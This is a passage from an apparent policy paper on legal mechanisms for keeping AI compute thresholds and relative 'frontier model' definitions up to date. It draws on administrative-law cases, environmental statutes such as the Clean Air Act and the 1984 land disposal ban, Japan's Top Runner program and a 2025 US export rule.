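Legal scholars have argued for decades over how much these risks slow agencies down. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" since the mid-1970s. Courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements, and agencies had responded by taking longer, proposing fewer rules and using informal guidance instead. In his example, the Federal Trade Commission needed one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule in the 1960s. By the time he wrote, he thought an average rule might take five.

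*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tested McGarity's claim against 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. If he was right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more proposals and taken longer over the rest. Instead, the average number of final rules per year rose by more than half, and the share of proposals that became rules fell only from 89 to 88 percent.

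The department did take longer to finish its rules. Before 1976 it finished about 90 percent within a year of proposing them. From 1976 it finished only 65 percent within a year and needed about two years to reach 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee think the delay may have been worthwhile, because the department also explained its rules better. The average final rule from the National Park Service, for instance, grew from 849 words to 4,014.

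Other statistical studies found little sign of ossification. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites research on 150 EPA rules in which White House review had almost no connection with how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all federal agencies writing rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal got older. But law professor Richard Pierce argued in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that people with expert knowledge of the agencies overwhelmingly see a serious problem.

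The Interior Department study measures only the time between a proposal and the final rule, so it would have missed most of the EPA's work on its ethylene oxide rule, which came before the proposal. It also misses rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court. The study is good evidence against the claim that rulemaking stopped, but weak evidence that courts and procedure cause little delay.

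Whether rulemaking counts as slow also depends on the standard used. Yackee and Yackee took theirs from McGarity's examples and treated two years as acceptable. That pace is acceptable for rules on national parks but would be too slow for updating a compute threshold.

*Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that statutory deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. The article warns that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions and pull staff away from work that has no deadline. According to its figures, quoted in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant actions.

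Wu proposes rewarding agencies that act on time by letting courts review their rules less closely. An AI law could do this for an annual threshold update, since a court doesn't need to examine every step in a calculation that the regulator repeats each year. But Wu accepts that the idea may be wrong where the agency's aims conflict with Congress's. A regulator that wanted to exempt nearly every developer could publish a very high threshold on time, and a court would then have little power to correct it.

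### Authority to define a term

An agency that changes a definition must show that the legislature gave it the power to do so. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

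According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a federal energy statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for small electric motors. The statute defined that term too loosely to settle every case and didn't expressly authorize the department to refine the definition. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors of more than 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

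Today a court would choose whichever of the two definitions it thought fitted the statute better, and the department might well lose. If Congress had written that the department "shall determine by rule" which motors are small, the court would ask only whether the department had stayed within that power and given good reasons for its choice. An AI statute that told an agency to write safety standards for "frontier models", without letting it decide which models those are, would leave the agency in the same position as the Department of Energy.

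Express authority can still be too narrow or too vague. If a statute lets an agency revise a compute threshold, the agency probably can't switch to capability scores when compute stops being useful. Very broad wording is open to challenge under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. The case concerned carbon limits that the EPA had set for power plants on the assumption that their owners would shift production from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court had suspended the limits in 2016, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful, and they never took effect.

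*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a licensing system. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then developers invent a kind of model that needs little compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A skeptical court might decide that Congress never clearly approved licensing for a new part of the industry. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the measures an agency may use and stating that the agency may extend the law to models with low training compute.

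Congress must also give an agency some guidance on how to use its power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical limit on how much the Federal Communications Commission can make telephone companies pay to subsidize phone and internet service. The Supreme Court upheld the subsidy program by six votes to three, because the statute described what the money was for and whom it should help. An AI statute therefore doesn't need to give the highest and lowest thresholds that an agency may choose, but it should state whether the threshold is meant to keep pace with the most advanced models or to mark a fixed level of danger.

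*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) affects how long a definition remains open to challenge. The case concerned the general six-year limit on suing federal agencies over their rules. A truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The Court allowed the suit because the six years begin when a rule first injures the plaintiff. A startup founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a definition from 2028. Congress can prevent this by setting a short filing period that begins on publication, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

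### Delegation in California and the EU

Under the California courts' own test for delegating power to state agencies, the legislature must settle the fundamental policy questions and give adequate direction for carrying them out, but it can leave the rest to the agency. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have passed, because it told the Attorney General to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier and listed factors to consider. Senator Becker's SB 27 would let officials limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research. Limiting research is a more basic policy choice than deciding which developers to cover, so the bill would need to give clearer direction on how strict the limits should be and why.

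California courts make much the same distinction as *Loper Bright*. If the legislature has given an agency power to make a rule, the court asks whether the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary. If the agency is only interpreting the statute, the court decides the meaning itself and gives the agency's view whatever weight it deserves.

The legislature can also delegate to a formula. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court approved a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. Opponents said this would let other governments set Alhambra's wages. The court replied that Alhambra's own voters or council would make the basic decision by adopting the formula.

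In the EU, a majority of all members of Parliament can block a delegated act that sets a new compute threshold, as can a qualified majority of the Council. If neither blocks it, opponents have about two months to ask a court to annul the act. Any member state can sue, but a company generally has to show that the act directly concerns it. The act stays in force during the case unless the court separately orders its suspension.

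EU courts can annul the Commission's delegated acts. In 2019 the Commission adopted one that classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens. Manufacturers and suppliers sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because the Commission had relied on a flawed assessment of a key study. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in August 2025, almost six years after the Commission adopted the act. A court could likewise annul a compute threshold based on a single estimate of algorithmic efficiency, so the Commission would be safer explaining why it preferred that estimate to the others.

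### Loosening a rule

An agency with the power to lower a compute threshold can usually raise it too. Courts let an agency reverse its policy under a new administration if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, which don't have to be better than the reasons for the old policy. Reversal is a separate risk from delay, because an agency can loosen a definition on time and by the correct procedure.

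Postponing a rule can be much faster than making one. The EPA proposed new controls on oil and gas facilities in November 2021 and finalized them in March 2024. In July 2025 it extended several deadlines through a rule that took effect the day it was published. GAO's *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025) explains that the EPA used the "good cause" exception to skip advance notice and comment. The EPA argued that the changes were limited and that the existing deadlines were too close to allow time for comments. It expected the extensions to save $750 million and to cause $170 million in climate damage, health costs and lost gas.

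The EPA used the same exception that month to postpone several deadlines in its 2024 rule for steel mills until April 2027. The public could comment only after the EPA had made the change. The EPA estimated that the delay would save the mills up to half a million dollars a year and result in 120 more tons of toxic emissions by 2027. It published another steel rule in December 2025, and Clean Air Council's *Petition for Review* (2025) challenged that rule on behalf of five groups.

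The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the government's original manual on these procedures gave immediate safety as an example of good cause. The EPA, however, was using the good-cause exception to postpone safety measures. An agency can also create the urgency itself by waiting until a deadline is close.

In February 2026, EPA's *Hazardous and Solid Waste Management System* (2026) also extended deadlines for sites containing coal ash. The same month, the agency repealed toxic-air requirements for coal- and oil-fired power plants. Earthjustice (2026) and lawyers from other groups challenged the repeal in March. The White House has also made it easier to loosen rules. In October 2025 it set a presumptive 28-day limit on its own review of deregulatory actions, according to the National Law Review.

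The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a toxic-air standard without a new rule. The exemption can last up to two years at a time if the technology to comply isn't available and an exemption would serve national security. President Trump used this power to exempt 40 sterilization plants. A similar clause in an AI law would be easy to invoke, since governments already treat leading AI companies as important to national security.

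Congress can cancel a recent federal rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. The agency then can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it. In 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel an EPA rule on toxic emissions from tire factories. If Congress canceled a rule that lowered a compute threshold, the regulator might be unable to lower the threshold again even after the evidence had changed.

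### Anti-backsliding clauses

Some environmental statutes contain anti-backsliding clauses, which prevent an agency from making certain protections weaker.

| Statute | What the clause prevents | Where it leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 172(e) | Weaker controls in areas that had not met a national air limit when the EPA relaxed it | Areas that had met the limit, and standards for individual industries |
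| Clean Water Act, section 402(o) | Looser limits when officials renew a discharge permit | Exceptions for new information, technical mistakes and major changes to a plant |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1412(b)(9) | A revised standard that protects health less well | Standards that a court strikes down |
| Energy Policy and Conservation Act, section 325(o) | A revised appliance standard that permits more energy use | Standards that nobody tightens in the first place |

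Clauses that bar an agency from weakening its standards can work. In 2001 the Department of Energy issued a strict efficiency standard for air conditioners just before a change of administration. The new administration postponed the standard and then replaced it with a weaker one. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the replacement because the ban on weakening had applied from the day the department published the original standard. If the ban had begun only when manufacturers had to comply, the department could have avoided it by postponing the standard first. An AI law should likewise ban the weakening of a new threshold from the day it is published.

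An agency can also get around a clause by asking a court to cancel one of the agency's own rules. In September 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down drinking-water limits on four PFAS, arguing that it had followed the wrong procedure when it issued them in 2024. If a court grants such a request, the clause does not apply because the agency has not revised the limits. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused a similar EPA request and upheld the fine-particle rule. States and outside groups can defend a rule the agency has abandoned if the court lets them join the case.

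A ban on raising the compute threshold would suit an AI law meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, except where better defenses had made the covered models safe. It would defeat a law meant to cover the leading developers, because their training runs keep growing and the threshold has to rise with them. A better clause for the second kind of law would let the regulator raise the threshold only after listing publicly the models that would no longer be covered and explaining why none of them still needs supervision. The clause should also apply to postponements and exemptions, since the EPA has recently relied on both. It still wouldn't bind the legislature, which can narrow the law at any time, as New York's did with the RAISE Act.

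## Definitions tied to the best performer

An agency that revises a number has to defend the new one in court, and the next administration may change it back. A legislature can avoid some of those disputes with a relative definition, which refers to the current best performer and changes when the best performer improves. American environmental law has used such standards since the 1970s, mostly to decide how much a polluter must do to limit pollution.

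### Limits set by the cleanest plants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act sets a minimum strictness, which lawyers call the floor, for each industry's limits on toxic air pollutants. A new plant must control its emissions at least as well as the "best controlled similar source" does in practice. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent of their industry, or of the best five plants if the industry has fewer than 30.

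Take an invented industry with eight plants, which emit the following amounts of a toxic metal in grams per ton of product.

| Plant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 |

A new plant may emit no more than 2 grams. For existing plants, the floor is the average of the best five, (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 5, or 4 grams. Five of the eight plants have to cut emissions, including D and E, whose figures went into the average. The EPA then considers whether a stricter limit would be practicable given its cost, energy use and other effects, as the D.C. Circuit (2015) explains. If not, it sets the limit at the floor.

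The word "average" leaves the agency a lot of room. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, notes that the EPA has read it in different ways. Emissions vary from one test to the next, so the agency has sometimes used an upper prediction limit, a value that a future test result will very probably stay below. For n results with mean m and standard deviation s, the limit for one future result is

m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

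where t depends on n and on how certain the agency wants to be. If each of the five best figures came from a single test, s is 1.58, and t is 3.75 for 99 percent certainty. The floor becomes 10.5 grams instead of 4, and only plants G and H have to do anything. The allowance is so large because five results say little about how much emissions vary.

In a 2018 case about brick kilns, the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had not properly justified adjusting five floors, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. EPA*. The court also held that the EPA had contradicted the requirement to base limits on the "best" performers by letting companies choose the unit of measurement for their kilns' limits, since a plant can look good in one unit and mediocre in another.

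None of these limits updates automatically. The EPA has to collect the data, calculate the floor and issue a rule, and existing plants then have up to three years to comply. The D.C. Circuit has ruled that the EPA need not recalculate the floor when it revises limits in its eight-year review, according to Justia's summaries of *Assoc. of Battery Recyclers v. EPA, et al* (2013) and *Nat'l Assoc. for Surface Finishing v. EPA* (2015). If plants A to E halved their emissions, their average would fall to 2 grams, but the legal limit could stay at 4.

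A standard based on the best performers can still reflect who was best two decades ago. The EPA based its 2003 limits for steel mills on the five best-performing mills, and when it finished its overdue reviews in 2020, it concluded that no revisions were necessary, according to FindLaw. A later review led to new standards, including some for slag processing, with deadlines of one or two years, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026).

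One argument against recalculating the floor every time is that a relative standard can tighten simply because companies obey it. Suppose plants D to H cut their emissions to 4 grams. The best five plants now emit 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 grams, so a recalculated floor would be 3.4. Once the plants met that floor, the next would be about 3.0, and later ones would keep falling toward 2, even if nobody had invented a better way to control the metal.

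Basing standards on the best plants made it easier for the EPA to write rules. Before 1990, section 112 told the agency to set health-based limits with an ample margin of safety. This proved nearly impossible in practice, according to Morag-Levine's *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards*, a comparison of American and European air pollution law. After Congress told the EPA to base standards on the best plants instead, it wrote them for more than a hundred industries. The agency needed emissions data, but it didn't first have to settle how much of each pollutant was safe. An AI regulator would also find it easier to identify the most advanced models than to determine how much compute a dangerous model needs.

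### Best technology, permit by permit

The construction permit program of 1977 requires large new or modified plants in areas with acceptable air to use the "best available control technology". The authority that issues the permit, usually a state agency, decides what that is for each plant, weighing energy use, environmental effects and cost. No national rule specifies it. Once a better filter works at one plant, the authority can require it at the next. Permit agencies made hundreds of these decisions a year, so they had many chances to keep up with improvements in technology.

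Morag-Levine describes the practice of the first decade as "bottom-up", meaning that the company proposed a technology and the authority had to justify anything stricter. States played little part, and limits ended up at or near the federal minimum. In 1987 the EPA switched to a "top-down" method, in which the company starts from the most effective technology available and has to justify not installing it. Congress hadn't changed the statutory standard, so only the burden of proof was different.

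A stricter test, the "lowest achievable emission rate", applies in areas with unacceptable air. A new plant must match the strictest rate that any state's plan requires of its type of plant, or the lowest rate that any such plant achieves in practice, unless its owner shows that the plant can't. This standard comes the closest of all these to updating itself, because one cleaner plant anywhere in the country can change what the next permit requires.

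Permit-by-permit standards have two weaknesses. They apply to a plant only when somebody builds or changes it, so old plants can carry on as before. They also need staff for every decision, which is why the EPA feared that permit programs would collapse if they had to cover millions of buildings for their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI regulator could probably decide individually on a few dozen training runs a year, but not on thousands.

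### Japan's Top Runner program

Japan applies the same idea to the energy efficiency of products such as refrigerators, air conditioners and cars. Under the Top Runner program, which began in 1999, the government sets a target for each product category based on the most efficient product on the market, adjusted for expected technical progress. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to bring the average efficiency of the products they sell up to the target. A company can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. The government enforces the targets mainly through publicity, backed by orders and small fines.

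Manufacturers have often beaten the targets. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reported that refrigerators became 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, when it had expected 31 percent. Computers improved by 99 percent between 1997 and 2005, against an expected 83 percent. The program's contribution is hard to determine, because computers were improving quickly everywhere, and a target that a whole industry beats easily may have been too low. The refrigerator figures also depended on a test that Japan revised in 2006 because refrigerators were using far more electricity in homes than in the laboratory.

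Officials also have to decide which products can count as the best performer. When Japan set its 2015 fuel economy targets, it excluded hybrid cars, which it considered a special technology. The 12 percent rule in section 112 of the Clean Air Act similarly excludes plants that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate. Both exclusions prevent an exceptional newcomer from setting the standard for everyone else, but they also ignore the most recent progress.

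### Relative definitions of frontier AI

Under a best-performer standard, other plants may have to meet stricter requirements when the cleanest plant improves. A relative definition of frontier AI has the opposite effect, because an improvement in the best model removes the models behind it from the law's coverage.

The EU AI Act pairs its compute threshold with a definition of this kind. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. A developer can rebut the Act's presumption based on compute by showing that its model is less capable than those. The developer has to prove this, just as the company has to make the case under the top-down method for permits. A model that used a lot of compute but has fallen behind could therefore leave the strictest category without anyone amending the threshold.

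But Article 3(64) doesn't specify how far behind the leaders a model must be to fall outside the definition. Read literally, it covers only models that match or exceed the leaders, perhaps a handful at any time, while Kumar and Manning forecast that the compute threshold will soon cover more than a hundred. If most of their developers tried to rebut the presumption, the Commission would need a consistent standard for how much less capable a model must be, and would have to develop it case by case.

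The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by AI companies, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum uses this definition to decide which companies can join, and deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art to admit more of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its own test, performance no more than a year behind the best, as similar to the Forum's. The main difference it mentions is that its test also covers systems built around models.

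The year's delay helps developers plan. A company that expects to release a model in nine months will have it compared with models that have already been out for at least three months. The company knows those models' scores before it trains its own, although it still has to forecast its own model's score. Under the EU's comparison, it has to forecast its competitors' models too.

A one-year window covers a wider range of capability when progress is fast and a narrower range when it is slow. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a model could be 14 points behind the leader and still count as frontier. If progress slowed to 2 points a year, the window would be 2 points wide, much less than the uncertainty of about 7 points in Epoch's score for Gemini 3 Pro. Coverage would then depend largely on measurement error. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself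 warns that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. Faster progress would bring more systems into scope, whether or not they were dangerous.

### The 2025 export rule

The US government wrote a relative definition into a binding rule in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export the weights (trained parameters) of closed models, whose developers don't publish them, if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to determine which open-weight model was the most powerful.

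At first the exemption would have made little difference, since no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations and the Bureau judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It would have mattered more as open models improved. If they were six months behind the best closed models, the license requirement would have covered roughly the latest six months of progress.

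The Bureau described the exemption in two ways that don't match. Its explanation exempts models less *powerful* than the best open one. The technical note in the rule exempts models trained with fewer *operations* than a developer would need to match the best open one on a combination of widely used benchmarks. Suppose matching it takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer that used 4 × 10^26 and still produced a weaker model would be exempt only under the explanation, while an efficient developer that beat the open model with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt only under the note. The note is easier to apply before training, but like any compute threshold it fails to cover efficient developers.

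Another provision let a developer train an open model further without a license, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the amount in the technical note, whichever was higher. In the same example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which might be enough to make a model better than any open one.

The ranking was never tested in practice. Before companies had to comply in May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

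### A dangerous model that falls behind

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases the best model in the world, and that it can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under a one-year test, the law stops covering the model early in 2028, once the state of the art is more than a year ahead of it. The model can still do everything it could do at release. If the law was the only reason the company tested the model for misuse and protected its weights, the company can now stop doing both.

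The newcomers are a bigger problem than the old model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, another developer could train an equally capable model in January 2029 with a hundredth of the compute. That model would be two years behind at release, so the law would never cover it. Many more companies could afford to build it, including some without safety staff. A company could even base its business on staying thirteen months behind the leaders. SB 1047's May 2024 draft would have covered such models, because it compared them with the models of a fixed year.

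A serious counterargument is that a given ability becomes less dangerous as everyone else adapts. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a version of this argument when it said that spreading AI in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights were available around the world. For example, someone who attacks a bank in 2029 with a model from 2027 may face software that much better models have already checked for flaws.

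That argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A company can patch its software in days, but new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer, and the release of a better model doesn't make anybody immune. Experience with one model also doesn't carry over completely to another. After two years of use, people may know the 2027 model's weaknesses well, but the cheap 2029 model is new and nobody has studied it, even if it gets the same score.

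A legislature that accepts the argument need not drop models from coverage automatically. It could first require a regulator to find that defenses against a model's particular dangers have caught up. It could also keep separate tests for specific risks alongside the relative one, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. Those tests would also cover specialized systems, such as a model trained on biological data that does too badly on general benchmarks to come near the frontier.

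The export rule exempted models weaker than the best open one for a different reason. The Bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal them when a better model was free to download, not that they were safe. That reasoning makes sense for an export control, which is meant to keep weights out of the wrong hands, but it is a poor reason to excuse a developer from reporting accidents or testing for misuse. In a safety law, the same exemption would also shrink coverage as soon as somebody published the weights of a more dangerous model, and a foreign company could release American developers from their duties this way.

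### Who ranks the models

Under a relative definition, somebody has to decide which model is best and how far behind the others are. The Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to provide evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The export rule let an exporter classify its own model, using government guidance or a technical opinion, or ask the Bureau to classify it.

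Self-assessment is less risky for the Forum than for a law, because a company that wants to join the Forum has a reason to make its model look good, while one that wants to avoid legal duties has a reason to make its model look weak. The second company can easily do this by limiting the model's reasoning time, denying it tools, counting only the first attempt, or picking benchmarks on which it does badly. The brick makers' choice of units gave them a similar opportunity. A regulator should therefore run its own tests, with enough computing power to get the model's best performance.

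Cheating to raise a score also matters, because each model's status depends on the leader's score. If a developer trains its model on the benchmark questions, the apparent frontier rises and weaker models drop out of coverage, even though real capabilities haven't changed.

Unreleased models complicate the ranking further. The Forum compares a model only with others that are widely deployed. When a leading company doesn't release its best model, the bar stays below the true state of the art and more of the followers remain covered, which seems the safer mistake. If a regulator counted secret models, a company's duties could depend on a competitor's system it had never heard of, and it couldn't check the comparison. The Clean Air Act's 12 percent rule likewise uses only plants for which the EPA has emissions information.

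The law can still cover secret models even if it leaves them out of the comparison. A developer may use its best model internally for months, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audits to include that use. Such a model would meet any relative test, but a regulator can't rank a model it doesn't know exists, so the law would still need a compute threshold for reporting large training runs.

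## Automatic adjustment, fallback rules and fast amendment

A compute threshold for reporting goes out of date if the agency or legislature responsible for it stalls. Some laws contain provisions that update a number anyway or attach consequences to delay. Most of these provisions come from outside AI law and have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

### Thresholds tied to an index

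Indexing adjusts a number in a law automatically, using a formula in the law itself. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the US government before large mergers, indexes the thresholds that determine which mergers it covers. Its basic threshold stayed at $15 million for 24 years, while inflation brought ever smaller deals under the Act. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005, in line with the gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another statute or a contested rulemaking.

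A compute threshold meant to track the leading developers could use the formula

T(t) = T(0) × L(t) / L(0),

where T is the threshold and L(t) is the training compute of the third-largest run completed by the end of year t. Using the third-largest run prevents one extravagant developer from moving the threshold for everyone. If the law starts at 10^26 FLOP when the third-largest run is 4 × 10^26, the threshold will always be a quarter of that run. To hold a danger line instead, the law would replace L with the least compute that anyone has needed to reach a fixed set of dangerous capabilities.

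The first version needs a complete list of large training runs, so developers would have to report them. The second needs yearly tests to find the cheapest model at a fixed capability level. No government publishes either series, whereas merger law relies on national accounts that a federal agency has compiled for decades. Epoch AI's estimates are the nearest substitute, but a private research group can change its methods or stop publishing. Many contracts still depended on the main dollar version of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, when banks stopped setting it in June 2023. Congress had passed a statute the year before to supply a replacement. An AI law would need to name a successor series from the start.

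A legislature without a reliable series could assume a yearly rate and write it into the formula. If the assumed rate is a and the true rate is b, the threshold is wrong by a factor of (a/b)^t after t years. The rates in the table are within or close to the range of published estimates, except in the second row, which shows the case where growth in training runs slows sharply.

| What the threshold follows | Assumed yearly factor | True yearly factor | Threshold after five years |
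|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest runs | 5 | 4 | 3 times too high |
| Growth of the largest runs | 5 | 2 | 98 times too high |
| Efficiency gains | 3 | 4 | 4 times too high |
| Efficiency gains | 3 | 10 | 412 times too high |
| Efficiency gains | 10 | 3 | 412 times too low |

A threshold that is off by a factor of three or four can still serve as an initial filter, but one that is off by a factor of 400 is useless. Errors do not compound in a formula that uses fresh measurements, because each year's figure replaces the previous one, along with any mistake in it.

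The formula can also be wrong. In 1972 Congress indexed Social Security pensions to prices, starting in 1975, but the formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired, so their future pensions would have grown much faster than Congress intended. Congress corrected the formula in 1977, and retirees born just after the cutoff complained for years that they received less than slightly older people with similar careers. Indexing removes the need for routine decisions, but someone still has to be able to correct the formula quickly.

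### Figures fixed years ahead

A law can instead specify its future thresholds. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* describes a small example in US export rules for advanced chips. Under rules from 2025, some chips were not presumed to need a license if an approved company attested that they had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

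That is an increase of a third in about four years. If the number of transistors on comparable chips doubled every two years, it would quadruple in that time, and the rule would cover many more chips. A threshold indexed to transistor counts would have risen with them.

With a schedule, a company planning a training run for 2029 can look up the 2029 threshold today, and nobody has to collect data or argue about it. But a schedule still relies on an assumed rate, so its errors compound in the same way. If it assumes fivefold annual growth and the true rate is fourfold, the threshold will be only about twice as high as it should be after three years, so a short schedule is fairly safe for a law that tracks the leading developers. A schedule is riskier for a threshold meant to mark danger, because the efficiency estimates differ so much.

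### The land disposal ban of 1984

Index formulas and schedules suit numbers that change predictably. Where a regulator has to use judgment, a legislature can instead pressure the regulator to act. Carlson and Burtraw conclude from the history of the Clean Air Act that agencies need broad discretion, with backstops such as deadlines and citizen suits to prevent inaction. A fallback rule is a stronger backstop because it changes the law if the agency misses its deadline.

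Congress wrote several fallback rules into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, after many members had lost patience with the EPA. The agency had to review hazardous wastes and set treatment standards for those that companies wanted to put in landfills or other land disposal sites. Its deadlines ran from 24 to 66 months after November 8, 1984. For one group of wastes, a statutory ban on land disposal took effect after 32 months. The EPA had to deal with most of the others in three batches, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. If it had set no standard for a waste by May 1990, a rule that lawyers called the "hammer" banned all land disposal of that waste.

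The EPA largely met these deadlines. It issued the rules for solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and those for the 32-month group in July 1987. It postponed standards for many wastes in the first two batches because missing those dates triggered only a milder rule. That rule let a company keep using a landfill that met minimum technical requirements if the company certified that it had no practical alternative. The standards for the last batch took effect on the deadline, May 8, 1990, although the EPA did not publish them until June 1, according to *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, an article on a later dispute.

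The same statute had no hammer for wastes the EPA added to its list after 1984. The agency had six months to write a treatment standard for each one, but no ban followed if it was late. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed those deadlines and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The EPA then agreed to a court-supervised schedule and issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. The comparison is imperfect because six months was much less time than Congress allowed for the original wastes, but the same agency was writing the same type of standard under the same statute.

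Companies often gain from a late rule, but the ban gave them reason to press the EPA to act, because delay would have closed their landfills to them. The pressure didn't guarantee good rules. A court later found that the May 1990 standards for some wastes left other hazardous constituents untreated, and the EPA had to reconsider those standards.

The 1984 amendments also included a fallback for extending coverage to smaller businesses. Businesses that produced less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month had been exempt from most requirements. Congress told the EPA to write rules by March 31, 1986, for those that produced between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, which brought in more than 130,000 businesses. If the agency missed the deadline, minimum requirements in the statute would apply to them. The EPA published its rules a week before the deadline. A legislature writing an AI law could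 copy this approach almost directly, with a basic reporting duty for developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP that takes effect on a set date unless the regulator has written a better rule.

### Late air standards and case-by-case permits

Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act contains a milder fallback. In 1990 Congress gave the EPA until November 15, 2000, to finish its first toxic air standards for every listed industry. If a standard was 18 months late, each large plant in that industry had to apply for a permit. The permit authority, usually a state agency, then had to set limits for that plant equivalent to those the EPA would have set.

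The EPA missed the 2000 deadline for dozens of industries, so the plants' applications were due on May 15, 2002. In April 2002 the EPA split the application into two parts. Companies had to send a short notice in May but had another two years to submit the details a state would use to set limits. The Sierra Club sued, and after a settlement the EPA adopted an earlier timetable in 2003. It finished nearly all the missing standards by early 2004, before most plants needed individual limits.

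The threat of thousands of separate permit decisions probably helped the EPA finish the standards, but they were still more than three years late. The land ban took effect on a date set in the statute and required no application, whereas section 112(j) depended on an application that the EPA could redesign. Section 112(j) also covers only the first standard for an industry, and the eight-year reviews have no comparable fallback.

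### Which number applies after a missed date

SB 1047 would have left the old compute thresholds in force if California's agency missed its deadline for updating them, and most other AI updating clauses work the same way. This avoids a gap in the law but rewards whoever prefers the old threshold. If a law aims to cover models above a fixed level of danger, and its threshold should therefore fall, developers just below the old threshold benefit from every month of delay and have good reason to prolong it with objections and lawsuits. A strict fallback would lower the threshold by, say, a factor of ten if the agency missed its deadline, so those developers would want it to publish a more careful figure in time.

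The incentives differ in a law meant to cover only the leading developers. Each year a fixed threshold covers more developers who are not among the leaders, and they have reason to demand a revision. Keeping the old threshold is therefore already a fairly strict fallback for them.

A fallback also has to be manageable for those it covers. If a missed deadline would suddenly subject hundreds of small developers to expensive audits, the legislature would probably cancel the change before it took effect. Most of those developers could manage a short report, however. Congress similarly softened the land ban by letting the EPA postpone it for up to two years where the country had too little treatment capacity.

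An agency can avoid a strict fallback by announcing on the last day that the old figure is still adequate. Congress made this difficult in 1984 by specifying what the EPA had to find before it could allow land disposal. An AI statute could likewise let the regulator keep the old threshold only if it finds, with published evidence, that no model below the threshold has the capabilities the law is meant to address.

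### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

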